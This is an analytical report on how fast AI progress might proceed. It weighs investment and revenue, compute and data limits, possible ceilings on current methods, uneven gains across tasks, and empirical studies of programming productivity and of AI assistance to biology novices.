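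Both views depend on investors continuing to expect large returns. In Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio says progress could hit an unforeseen difficulty and cause a financial crash, because investors are counting on steady advances. He considers this unlikely. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital argues that only AGI could justify the spending proposed for the next decade. The technology analyst Benedict Evans disagrees. He argues that AI could pay for itself by changing advertising, search and software, and that the oil and gas industry already spends about $600 billion a year. Some of the financing is circular. For example, Nvidia pledged up to $100 billion to OpenAI, which agreed to buy billions of dollars of Nvidia's chips, so a loss of confidence in one company could quickly spread to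 the other.

Recent revenue makes a sudden collapse less likely. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of more than $65 billion a year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). That was well above the roughly $40 billion a year it was spending on compute and infrastructure. Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's figure near $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). Customers also want more than the companies can supply. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) describes paying users of Anthropic's models running into usage limits and outages.

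The same article points out that every new customer adds to compute costs, so rising revenue does not guarantee rising profit. The two companies' combined revenue of about $135 billion is also small compared with nearly $1 trillion of annual investment. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the two companies use only part of the new capacity and the equipment will last for several years. Still, the investment makes sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

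If investors lost confidence and budgets stayed flat, the compute developers could buy each year would grow only as fast as chips improved, or about 1.35-fold.

### What would slower compute growth cost?

The table estimates how long it would take to cross Davidson's central gap of four orders of magnitude in effective compute. The figures are this report's own calculations and exclude help from AI in research. Compute grows 4.5-fold a year in the first row and 1.4-fold a year in the others, about the rate that flat budgets would allow.

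| Scenario | Compute growth per year | Software growth per year | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trends continue | 4.5× | 3× | 3.5 |
| Compute slows, software does not | 1.4× | 3× | 6.4 |
| Half of software progress depends on compute | 1.4× | 2× | 9.1 |
| All software progress depends on compute | 1.4× | 1.3× | 15.8 |

The result depends heavily on whether software progress would slow with compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that some of it would. They trained small language models of two designs: the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target for predicting text, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a harder target that took larger training runs.

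Two changes that help most in large training runs account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. When their results are extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the switch to early Transformers makes training 352 times as efficient. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text adds a factor of 3.7. Improvements that help equally at every scale contribute a factor of only 2.6. A developer working with 10¹⁶ FLOP may have gained twentyfold from better algorithms in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to Moore's law.

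Some measured software progress therefore came from using an old discovery in larger and larger runs, and that progress would stop if compute stopped growing. New discoveries could still help, because developers already have enough chips to benefit from designs that work best at large scale. For that reason, the last row of the table is probably too pessimistic. But such designs might be harder to find, since their advantage may not show up in small tests.

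The 352-fold estimate is uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters and was trained with a tiny fraction of the compute used in a 2023 run. Better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The study also ends in 2023, before developers used much reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and it did not test improvements in training data.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute (the last row of the table). A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so their growth rates must be proportional, and halving compute growth would halve horizon growth. If compute growth fell from 4.5-fold to 1.4-fold, the time horizon's doubling time would rise from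 seven months to about 31.

To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose algorithms are nearly the same within each family. Models trained with ten times the compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long, and this relationship held fairly well across four orders of magnitude.

Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI will complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than it would if the trend continued. Harder milestones suffer longer delays because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

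The delays could be even longer, because extra compute seems to help slightly less at the top of the range in the Llama and Qwen data. Including this effect raises the delay in reaching one-week tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%.

These dates already need revising, because the forecast starts from the seven-month doubling time of 2019–2025 and time horizons have grown faster than that since 2023. AI may therefore pass more of the milestones before compute growth slows. The model also assumes there will be no software-driven explosion, so the delays it predicts are not evidence against one.

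### When does human-written text run out?

Larger training runs need more text. Under the usual rule, developers train on about 20 tokens per parameter, and each token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter. The text needed therefore grows with the square root of compute, so a run with a hundred times the compute needs ten times the text.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate that search engines index about 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judge that developers can use only 10–40% of it without harming performance much, but that repeating the good text during training is worth up to five times as much data. This gives an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens. Developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, in a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is a hundred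 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it would take just under three years to go from Grok 4 to a run of that size.

The text could run out earlier. Developers often train smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues think this would bring the date forward by a year. Many recent models are also sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that such models may need 240 tokens per parameter. A training run only eight times the size of Grok 4's would then need 400 trillion tokens.

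Other existing data would not postpone the limit for long. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that images, video and audio might triple the supply. By the square-root rule, that would allow nine times the compute, or about 16 months of growth. Private messages and closed social media might add a year and a half, but using them would violate people's privacy and probably bring lawsuits. Paying ten million people to type full time could produce about 70 trillion new words a year, but it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

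Better algorithms may help more. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If so, a fixed stock of text need not limit them.

### Training without human text

AI can also produce its own training data. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Models that train repeatedly on such output can become less accurate and less varied, although mixing in human text reduces the problem. Training on AI output works best when a computer can check the answers. For example, a model can attempt millions of maths problems and train only on the correct solutions.

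Developers extend this approach with training environments, which are simulated tasks that reward a model for good results. Chan and colleagues expect the approach to suit AI research well, because an agent can change a training method, run a test and see whether the change helped. In biology, feedback may have to come from experiments that are slow, expensive and hard to interpret.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. More money does not always get the data made faster. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments, says that the ones that teach models to resist malicious instructions need specialists in attacking AI systems, and that few good specialists are available to hire.

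Davidson thinks that automated researchers would soon find ways to learn from far less data. He points out that teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours, so such learning is possible, and he expects efficient learning methods to carry over between fields. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replies that much of the necessary data does not exist yet. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough recordings would take months and the first attempt to train on them would fail. He thinks many small delays like this would lengthen the takeoff by several years.

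The teenager's example shows that learning from little data is possible, but not how long researchers would need to reproduce it. Reed's argument is stronger for chipmaking than for software research, where laboratories can record their own work and test the results quickly. A shortage of data therefore seems more likely to make progress uneven across fields than to stop it everywhere at once.

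## Could current methods reach a ceiling, and what would follow?

Progress could level off even with plenty of chips and data if today's methods cannot produce general ability at any scale. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, is among the best-known doubters. Landymore reports that he thinks truly advanced AI will need "world models" that learn from physical data as well as language. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as still calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, with something else, according to Scott Alexander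 in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). Both men have nevertheless shortened their forecasts for AI able to replace a human worker. They once thought it was decades away, if it came at all, but by January 2026 they put it at about ten years, according to the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

### What today's models may lack

People can pick up a new task from a few examples, while training a model takes vast numbers of them, as LeCun has often objected. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top human rank in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, began by imitating 971,000 games between people. At ten minutes a game, that is more than 18 years of continuous play. The best reply is that a model needs such training only once. Afterwards it can work out a new pattern from a few examples in its prompt, and developers can run as many copies as their chips allow.

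But what a model works out from a prompt does not last, because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed after release. 80,000 Hours contrasts this with a new employee, who gets much better over the first few months in a job. In *AGI is still a decade away*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave the lack of lasting learning as one reason for that estimate.

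Developers may have had little reason to build models that learn on the job. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten points out that they replace their models every few months, so a company whose copy had learned on the job would have to start again at each upgrade. Another reader separately argues that a model that learned a hundred times more slowly than a person would be unworkable, because it would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a person picks up in five or ten. Lasting learning is therefore little use unless models also learn from few examples. Frequent replacement explains why developers might not have tried hard, but it is not evidence that they would succeed.

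Marcus has long complained that neural networks cope badly with cases unlike their training data. His view gained some support in 2025 from reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Developers had trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. The problems came mostly from maths and programming, where a computer can check the result. Developers hoped the skill would carry over to messier work, because training models to follow instructions had carried over surprisingly well. According to 80,000 Hours, it mostly did not. The models became much better at maths and code but did not suddenly become able to book a flight or organise an event.

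Developers can respond by training directly on the messier tasks. 80,000 Hours credits this approach for the more independent agents that Anthropic released around the end of 2025. The approach works, but each new kind of task may need its own training.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes that extra work as a sign that something basic is missing. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he notes that eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and that a person who wants to do industrial design learns it without anyone adapting the brain first. He also argues that language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, which caps them at about the level of existing human knowledge. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did. Byrnes doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical text would do the same.

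### How earlier forecasts of a ceiling fared

AI research has twice lost much of its funding when its methods fell short of their promise. In the first "AI winter", in the 1970s, the British and American governments cut support after programs that handled toy problems failed on larger ones. In the second, from the late 1980s, companies gave up on expert systems, which relied on hand-written rules and failed in situations their developers had not foreseen. Critics were largely right about those methods, but other methods later overcame the same obstacles. Alexander dates the multi-layer neural network to 1967 and modern deep learning to 2010, so decades can pass before there are enough chips and data to make an idea work.

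The next well-known warning turned out to be premature. In November 2024, *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* in Hürriyet Daily News reported a growing belief in Silicon Valley that larger models were bringing smaller gains. Marcus called the idea that language models would scale to AGI a fantasy. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, said the "bigger is better" approach was bound to hit a limit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered that there was no wall.

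Weeks later, an OpenAI reasoning model passed the first version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI-1), for about $4,500 per puzzle. The new gains came mainly from reinforcement learning and from letting models think for longer, so the critics had a point about adding more text and parameters, but progress as a whole did not stop.

Doubts returned in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users that summer, and several technical findings made the previous year's gains look hard to repeat. The most important was that more than two thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to come from letting them think for longer, as 80,000 Hours reports. Developers were able to increase thinking time from almost nothing to about a minute per question, but the world did not have enough chips to increase it to a hundred minutes for ordinary use.

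Scaling reinforcement learning also looked likely to take a lot of compute. A model might write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether its final answer was right, not which steps had helped. Ord estimated that this training might use compute a millionth as efficiently as learning to predict text. Over 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their forecast for the first general AI system from July 2031 to November 2033.

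Both arguments have good replies. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, and OpenAI cut the cost of its ARC-AGI-1 result from $4,500 to $11 per puzzle in about a year. If developers spent all such savings on longer thinking, they could increase thinking time tenfold every 12 to 17 months without raising the cost of an answer. That rate is probably too high, because some of the savings come from smaller models that imitate larger ones and may benefit less from extra thinking. Still, thinking time can keep growing, though more slowly than in its first year.

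The figure of a millionth is based on little data from early reasoning models. Besides making models more reliable, reinforcement learning may extend what they can do. Several researchers told 80,000 Hours that older models almost never completed programming tasks that would take a person more than about ten minutes, however long the models had to think. Newer models can often complete tasks that would take a person hours.

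Opinion swung back toward earlier dates in February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released much stronger programming models on the same day. By July, the forecast in Metaculus's list of questions was October 2032, reversing a little under half of the previous year's delay. 80,000 Hours warns that opinion probably swung too far in both directions. It suggests that many small improvements had added up and that models had become good enough for ordinary workplaces, which can make steady progress feel like a sudden acceleration.

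Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes another failed forecast, from early 2026. A team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted that growth would soon level off, but the very next model did not fit the forecast. Alexander compares this with decades of projections that solar power's growth was about to slow. Every such trend must end eventually, but knowing this does little to help predict when.

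For people who distrust all models of AI progress, Alexander proposes a rule called Lindy's Law, which assumes that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted t years has a chance of s/(t + s) of ending within the next s years. He counts seven years since 2019, which gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. The choice of starting date makes a large difference:

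| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50% |
| Alexander's start of the scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| The Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% |

The top row applies if progress now depends on reinforcement learning and longer thinking, and a lower one if developers will keep finding new things to scale. We can't tell from the rule which is true.

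### Which objections survive?

Test results from 2026 have refuted the claim that language models cannot learn an unfamiliar task from little experience. ARC-AGI-3, a newer version of the puzzle test, puts the player into unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The narrower objection that training takes far more data than a person needs still holds.

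Recent results in mathematics cast doubt on Byrnes's proposed ceiling at existing human knowledge. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set. OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is stronger evidence, because no person had solved it. But checkable answers help most in mathematics, so neither result is much evidence of how well these gains would transfer to work that is harder to check.

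The objection that models don't retain what they learn still stands. 80,000 Hours saw little progress on this in 2025, and these benchmarks don't test a model over months in the same job. The difference between Astra's two scores suggests that good software around a model can make up for some of what it fails to retain. Weak transfer is also still a problem, but developers have made it matter less in practice by training on more kinds of task. Whether it limits progress depends on how many important tasks developers cannot train models on.

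Other claims were never testable. "Language models cannot become AGI" has no fixed meaning when developers keep adding reinforcement learning, tools and memory. If such a system succeeds, a sceptic can say it is no longer just a language model. The AAAI question about "current approaches" has the same problem, and Luccioni called the pursuit of AGI unrealistic without giving a date or test. The optimists' claim that developers will always find something else to scale is also hard to test, since only a long stall could prove it wrong.

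Byrnes offers a clearer test by predicting that language models will never found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. One such company would refute him, but the lack of one so far is weak evidence for a permanent ceiling. He still discussed a qualitatively different next generation of AI in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, recorded after a new version of Claude Code had surprised his interviewer.

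### A lasting lull

Bengio warns that AI progress could hit a wall, meaning an obstacle that nobody foresees and that researchers fail to get round quickly. If the resulting plateau lasted for years, investors would probably cut their spending, and people would have time to adapt their laws, jobs and institutions to the AI they already had. 80,000 Hours expects a milder slowdown if AGI has not arrived by about 2032, when developers would gain little more from taking a larger share of the world's chips, electricity and technical staff.

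Aviation shows how a technology can stay on a plateau. Alexander describes how each new kind of engine raised the airspeed record until that engine reached its limits. The record has remained at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next kind of engine. AI developers have much stronger incentives to look for a successor to current methods, and researchers can test many ideas on small models even if investment crashes. A lull in AI would therefore probably last only if a new method were hard to find, whatever happened to investment.

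Alexander also applies Lindy's Law to the search for new methods. The last advance as important as the Transformer came nine years ago, which gives a 25% chance of another within three years and a 50% chance within nine. He uses the first figure to argue that a need for new methods is no reason to dismiss the risk. But the same formula gives a 25% chance that the wait exceeds 27 years. Alexander thinks the search will go faster than the rule implies, because the field has many more researchers than before and AI will help them, but his argument still leaves room for a very long lull.

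### A sudden restart

Developers could scale up a new method quickly by using the chips, data centres and money that had accumulated during the plateau. Five years passed between the Transformer's invention and ChatGPT, and Astral Codex Ten attributes most of that time to scaling up. If a new method first worked in a training run of 10²¹ FLOP, developers increasing training compute fivefold a year from there would need about eight years to reach the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that xAI used for Grok 4. With the data centres already in place, they could try a run of that size within months.

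This effect is probably strongest after a lull of a few years. Landymore cites a Morgan Stanley projection that spending on data centres will reach $2.9 trillion by 2028, and much of that equipment would outlast a short lull. In a longer one, chips would wear out and companies might not replace them. Some of the advantage would remain, since at the recent rate of improvement a dollar would buy about 20 times as much computing after ten years. Chips would also help less if the new method needed data that nobody had collected, such as long recordings of robots at work.

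Alexander expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try ideas they already have. He then expects progress to resume from where language models stopped, at about the old rate. Ability would jump only if the new method were much better at turning the same compute into ability.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that a new kind of AI will go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in zero to two years, which would leave very little time for warnings. He infers from the human brain that general intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers haven't yet discovered. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units with a similar layered structure, and the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome.

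Byrnes guesses that the new AI could learn to human level on a single consumer graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022, so his forecast does not depend on stockpiled chips. He thinks going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take at most 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that reaches superintelligence through language models, it takes millions. Existing chips would matter afterwards, because he expects them to be enough to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs almost as soon as anyone can build one.

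He compares the last stretch with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to a skilled person's level takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that takes little more. This fits with Davidson's observation that AI needed decades to progress from weak to champion play, because the method that finally succeeded passed through the human range quickly even though the field as a whole moved slowly.

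The brain shows that such a method is possible, but not that most of the difficulty comes before the first useful results. Byrnes's estimate of 30 person-years depends on the second claim. His guess about compute matters less to the speed of a takeoff. Even if the method needed a million times more compute than he guesses, large companies could supply it with their existing data centres, although small groups could not.

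### Would a new method arrive gradually?

Christiano's argument that cruder but useful versions come first applies to new methods as well as improvements to old ones. He would also expect someone to have found an extremely powerful idea already, because many people are looking for profitable ones. Byrnes concedes that people rarely overlook such opportunities for years, but he gives wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions and adds that a simple mathematical proof can take a very long time to discover.

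In the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky gives examples from AI itself. AlphaGo contained little new technology but broke the trend in computer Go. The first AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, was not accurate enough to replace other methods, but its successor was. These cases show that a modest technical step can have a large effect in one field, but they are weaker evidence that it could do so in all fields at once.

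A new method could transform the economy gradually only if its early versions were worth paying for and at least one necessary improvement took a long time. Byrnes doubts that either condition would hold. A half-working method would have to compete with cheap, capable language models, so it would earn little until it could do something they could not. Once it worked, developers could quickly make it larger, run it faster and copy it. He sees no remaining bottleneck that would take hundreds of person-years of research to get from impressive early versions to superintelligence.

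A comment on *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that developers might get round the first problem by combining the new method with language models, or by using around 10²⁶ FLOP of compute to train it to imitate human work. An incomplete version could then improve existing products and earn money long before it could replace them.

Developers added reinforcement learning for reasoning to existing language models, sold the results within months and then improved them in steps. That roughly fits Christiano's account and supports it where a new method builds on the old one. It is much weaker evidence about a method that has to start from scratch, as Byrnes expects, because no such method has yet matched language models at general work.

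## Why is progress uneven across tasks and in its effects?

Language models have solved open problems in mathematics, yet developers have had to train them separately for much ordinary office work. AI is likely to master some tasks years before others, whatever method developers use. Even after AI masters a task, firms may take years to start using AI for it. Either delay can slow a takeoff or make a fast one look slow from outside.

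### Which tasks come first?

The roboticist Hans Moravec pictured AI's progress as water rising over a landscape, where each place is a task and its height is how hard the task is for a machine. Davidson uses this picture to explain the effective FLOP gap, which is how far the water has to rise between covering a fifth of the land and covering the last peak. A task's height can differ greatly from its difficulty for people. Multiplying ten-digit numbers lies at the bottom of the landscape, though few people can do it in their heads. Developers can also lower a task's height by collecting data on it or finding a way to score attempts.

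*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* lists features that make a task suitable for machines. One is plentiful training data, such as records of people doing the task. Another is similarity to what the model did in its first stage of training, which for a language model is predicting the next word.

Progress also tends to be faster on tasks whose results are easy to check, because developers can train a model on its own successful attempts. This helped raise models' scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath from about 5% to 97.6%, while performance on tasks that are harder to check automatically, such as booking flights, improved more slowly.

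A model can practice short tasks more often than long ones. In the time needed to attempt a month-long project once, a model could attempt a one-minute task tens of thousands of times. The step that caused a failure would also be easier to identify in a short task.

The consequences of errors mainly affect whether people will use AI for a task it can usually do. An AI that fails once in twenty attempts can be useful for drafting advertisements, because an editor can throw away the bad ones. That failure rate would be unacceptable for driving a car. Davidson adds that machines do well where a task rewards memorising a lot of information or never losing concentration, and worse where they have to practise in a simulation that differs from the real world.

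Programming has nearly all of the features that help AI improve at a task. AI can learn from a vast amount of public code, automated tests can check much of the work, and developers can usually undo a mistake before it reaches users. Rapid progress in programming is therefore a poor guide to how soon AI will master other work.

### What unevenness does to the length of a takeoff

Suppose AI needs 10³³ FLOP of effective compute to do the easiest fifth of cognitive tasks and 10³⁶ to do all of them. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the takeoff from 20% to 100% of tasks lasts three years. Now suppose that good data and easily checked results reduce the compute needed for the easiest fifth by a factor of 100, to 10³¹ FLOP, but don't change the compute needed for the hardest tasks. The takeoff then lasts five years, because AI reaches the 20% mark two years earlier and the 100% mark on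 the same date.

Brain sizes are therefore weak evidence about the gap. Davidson's estimate of one or two orders of magnitude comes from comparing people with each other and with chimpanzees. All of these brains learned in broadly similar ways, so the comparison shows how much a general improvement in ability might require, but not how much sooner a machine with special advantages could do the easiest fifth of tasks. A pocket calculator, for example, is better at arithmetic than any mathematician but has no general ability. The brain-based estimate is best read as the gap for a machine whose strengths are as balanced as a person's.

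People may also have special advantages, because evolution and a lifetime of learning shaped the brain very differently from the way developers train AI. Some tasks that people find easy may therefore be very hard for machines, which would widen the gap by raising the 100% mark.

Unevenness can also speed up a takeoff if AI research is among the easier things to automate. Davidson's median takeoff lasts 2.9 years when measured by tasks across the whole economy and 4.3 years when measured by tasks in software and hardware research. The research takeoff takes longer because it starts earlier. By the time AI can do a fifth of the economy's tasks, it may already do most of the research, so effective compute grows faster for the rest of the economy-wide takeoff.

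### Narrow and broad ability

Cunningham and colleagues take this possibility further by separating the narrow ability AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad ability it needs to do useful work across the economy. Only narrow ability feeds back into AI research, so algorithms could improve at an accelerating rate without broad ability doing the same.

They express the difference as a condition with two parts. The first is the strength of the research loop, meaning the percentage by which the pace of algorithmic improvement (dA/dt) rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. If it is above 1, efficiency accelerates. The second, which they call a superelasticity, measures how the effect of efficiency on broad ability changes as efficiency grows. It is negative if each further gain in efficiency adds less to broad ability. Broad ability accelerates only if the two add up to more than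 1.

In the invented example below, each doubling of efficiency takes a quarter less time than the one before but adds about half as much to broad ability.

| Doubling of efficiency | Time taken | Efficiency growth per month | Gain in broad ability | Broad ability growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.0 months | 9% | 40% | 4.3% |
| Second | 6.0 months | 12% | 20% | 3.1% |
| Third | 4.5 months | 17% | 10% | 2.1% |
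| Fourth | 3.4 months | 23% | 5% | 1.5% |

The loop has a strength of about 1.4 and the superelasticity is about −0.9, so the total is only 0.5. After 22 months, algorithms are 16 times as efficient, but broad ability has not quite doubled. Customers would therefore see progress slowing down even while researchers in the laboratory saw explosive gains in efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while a shortage of data may hold AI back in other work. They admit that the two kinds of ability are not so sharply separated. A narrow acceleration would probably extend to other tasks that are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and affect the real economy in those areas. It might eventually extend to work that is harder to check. It could also be harmful, since breaking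 into a computer system is another task with a clear test of success.

They also argue that the effect of efficiency on AI capability has stayed roughly constant so far, which would make the superelasticity close to zero. But they measure capability in their calibration with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and benchmark designers prefer questions that are easy to mark, so a constant effect on the index is weak evidence that broad ability is keeping up.

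### More code, less extra software

Even in programming, gains shrink on the way to a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They identified when developers first adopted AI tools, partly from Microsoft's usage records, and compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. The tools date from 2022 to 2026 and include autocomplete, agents that write code alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

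The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and add them to the project, and a release is a numbered version for users.

| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
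| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the continued need for people to review code and manage releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next, so extra code is a very poor replacement for a reviewer. If the two have equal weight in the constant-elasticity formula, doubling the code raises a stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code by only 26%. In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer advises firms to look for where people spend too much of their time and see whether AI can help there.

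Developers might adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy project, which would exaggerate its apparent effect. To limit this problem, the study matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Counting releases may understate the gain, because a developer who puts three times as many features into each monthly release still makes one release a month.

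However, data from app stores suggest that the loss is real. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has risen sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and less sharply on Google Play. Total use of new applications in their first three months has not risen on any of these, or on the software site SourceForge. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which, and their data leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves.

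*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one such company from the inside. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use, so its results are probably better than most firms could expect. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, including the first months of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

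Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, though some of this increase may have come from other changes at the company. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI had raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with experience. In their main estimate, developers gained about 12% when they started using AI, and most of the rest of the gain came with continued use.

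The gain also depended on the code. In a separate comparison, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% estimate is statistically uncertain. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so their age may not explain the larger gain.

Human review became a bottleneck here too, but the company partly relieved it. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but it would not show whether the code is getting harder to maintain.

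Pull requests can double at this company while releases across GitHub rise 30%, because a pull request is an intermediate step before a release. The company's experience suggests that managers can quickly ease a bottleneck in human checking if they are willing to accept less of it. That would be much harder where the law requires a person's approval or where mistakes are dangerous.

### From biology tests to the laboratory

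By 2025, leading language models outperformed experts on written tests about planning and troubleshooting biology experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge would help beginners with physical laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, on tasks that modelled the steps needed to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence.

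The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could not have detected a modest effect. The 95% interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

Other results are weak evidence of some benefit. 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps in the procedures. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, or no effect.

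The models' help also varied by task. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in molecular cloning the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. The trial is good evidence that, in mid-2025, models with high scores on written tests did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

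### Will the effects arrive slowly or all at once?

Davidson expects the use of AI to lag years behind its abilities, even if the AI does what people intend, for several reasons. New technologies, including computers and the internet, have usually taken decades to show up in growth figures. Workers and organisations that stand to lose from AI will try to block it. People will also hesitate to hand important decisions to AI, even with strong evidence that it is safe, so the need for human approval will keep limiting what it can do.

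The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for slow change, which they call "AI as normal technology". According to *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on their argument, people who watch benchmarks overestimate both how useful today's AI is and how quickly it is improving. In this view, deployment limits AI's abilities as well as its effects. Self-driving cars have taken so long partly because each version needed road trials to gather the data for the next. If most work is like driving in this respect, AI's abilities cannot get far ahead of its use.

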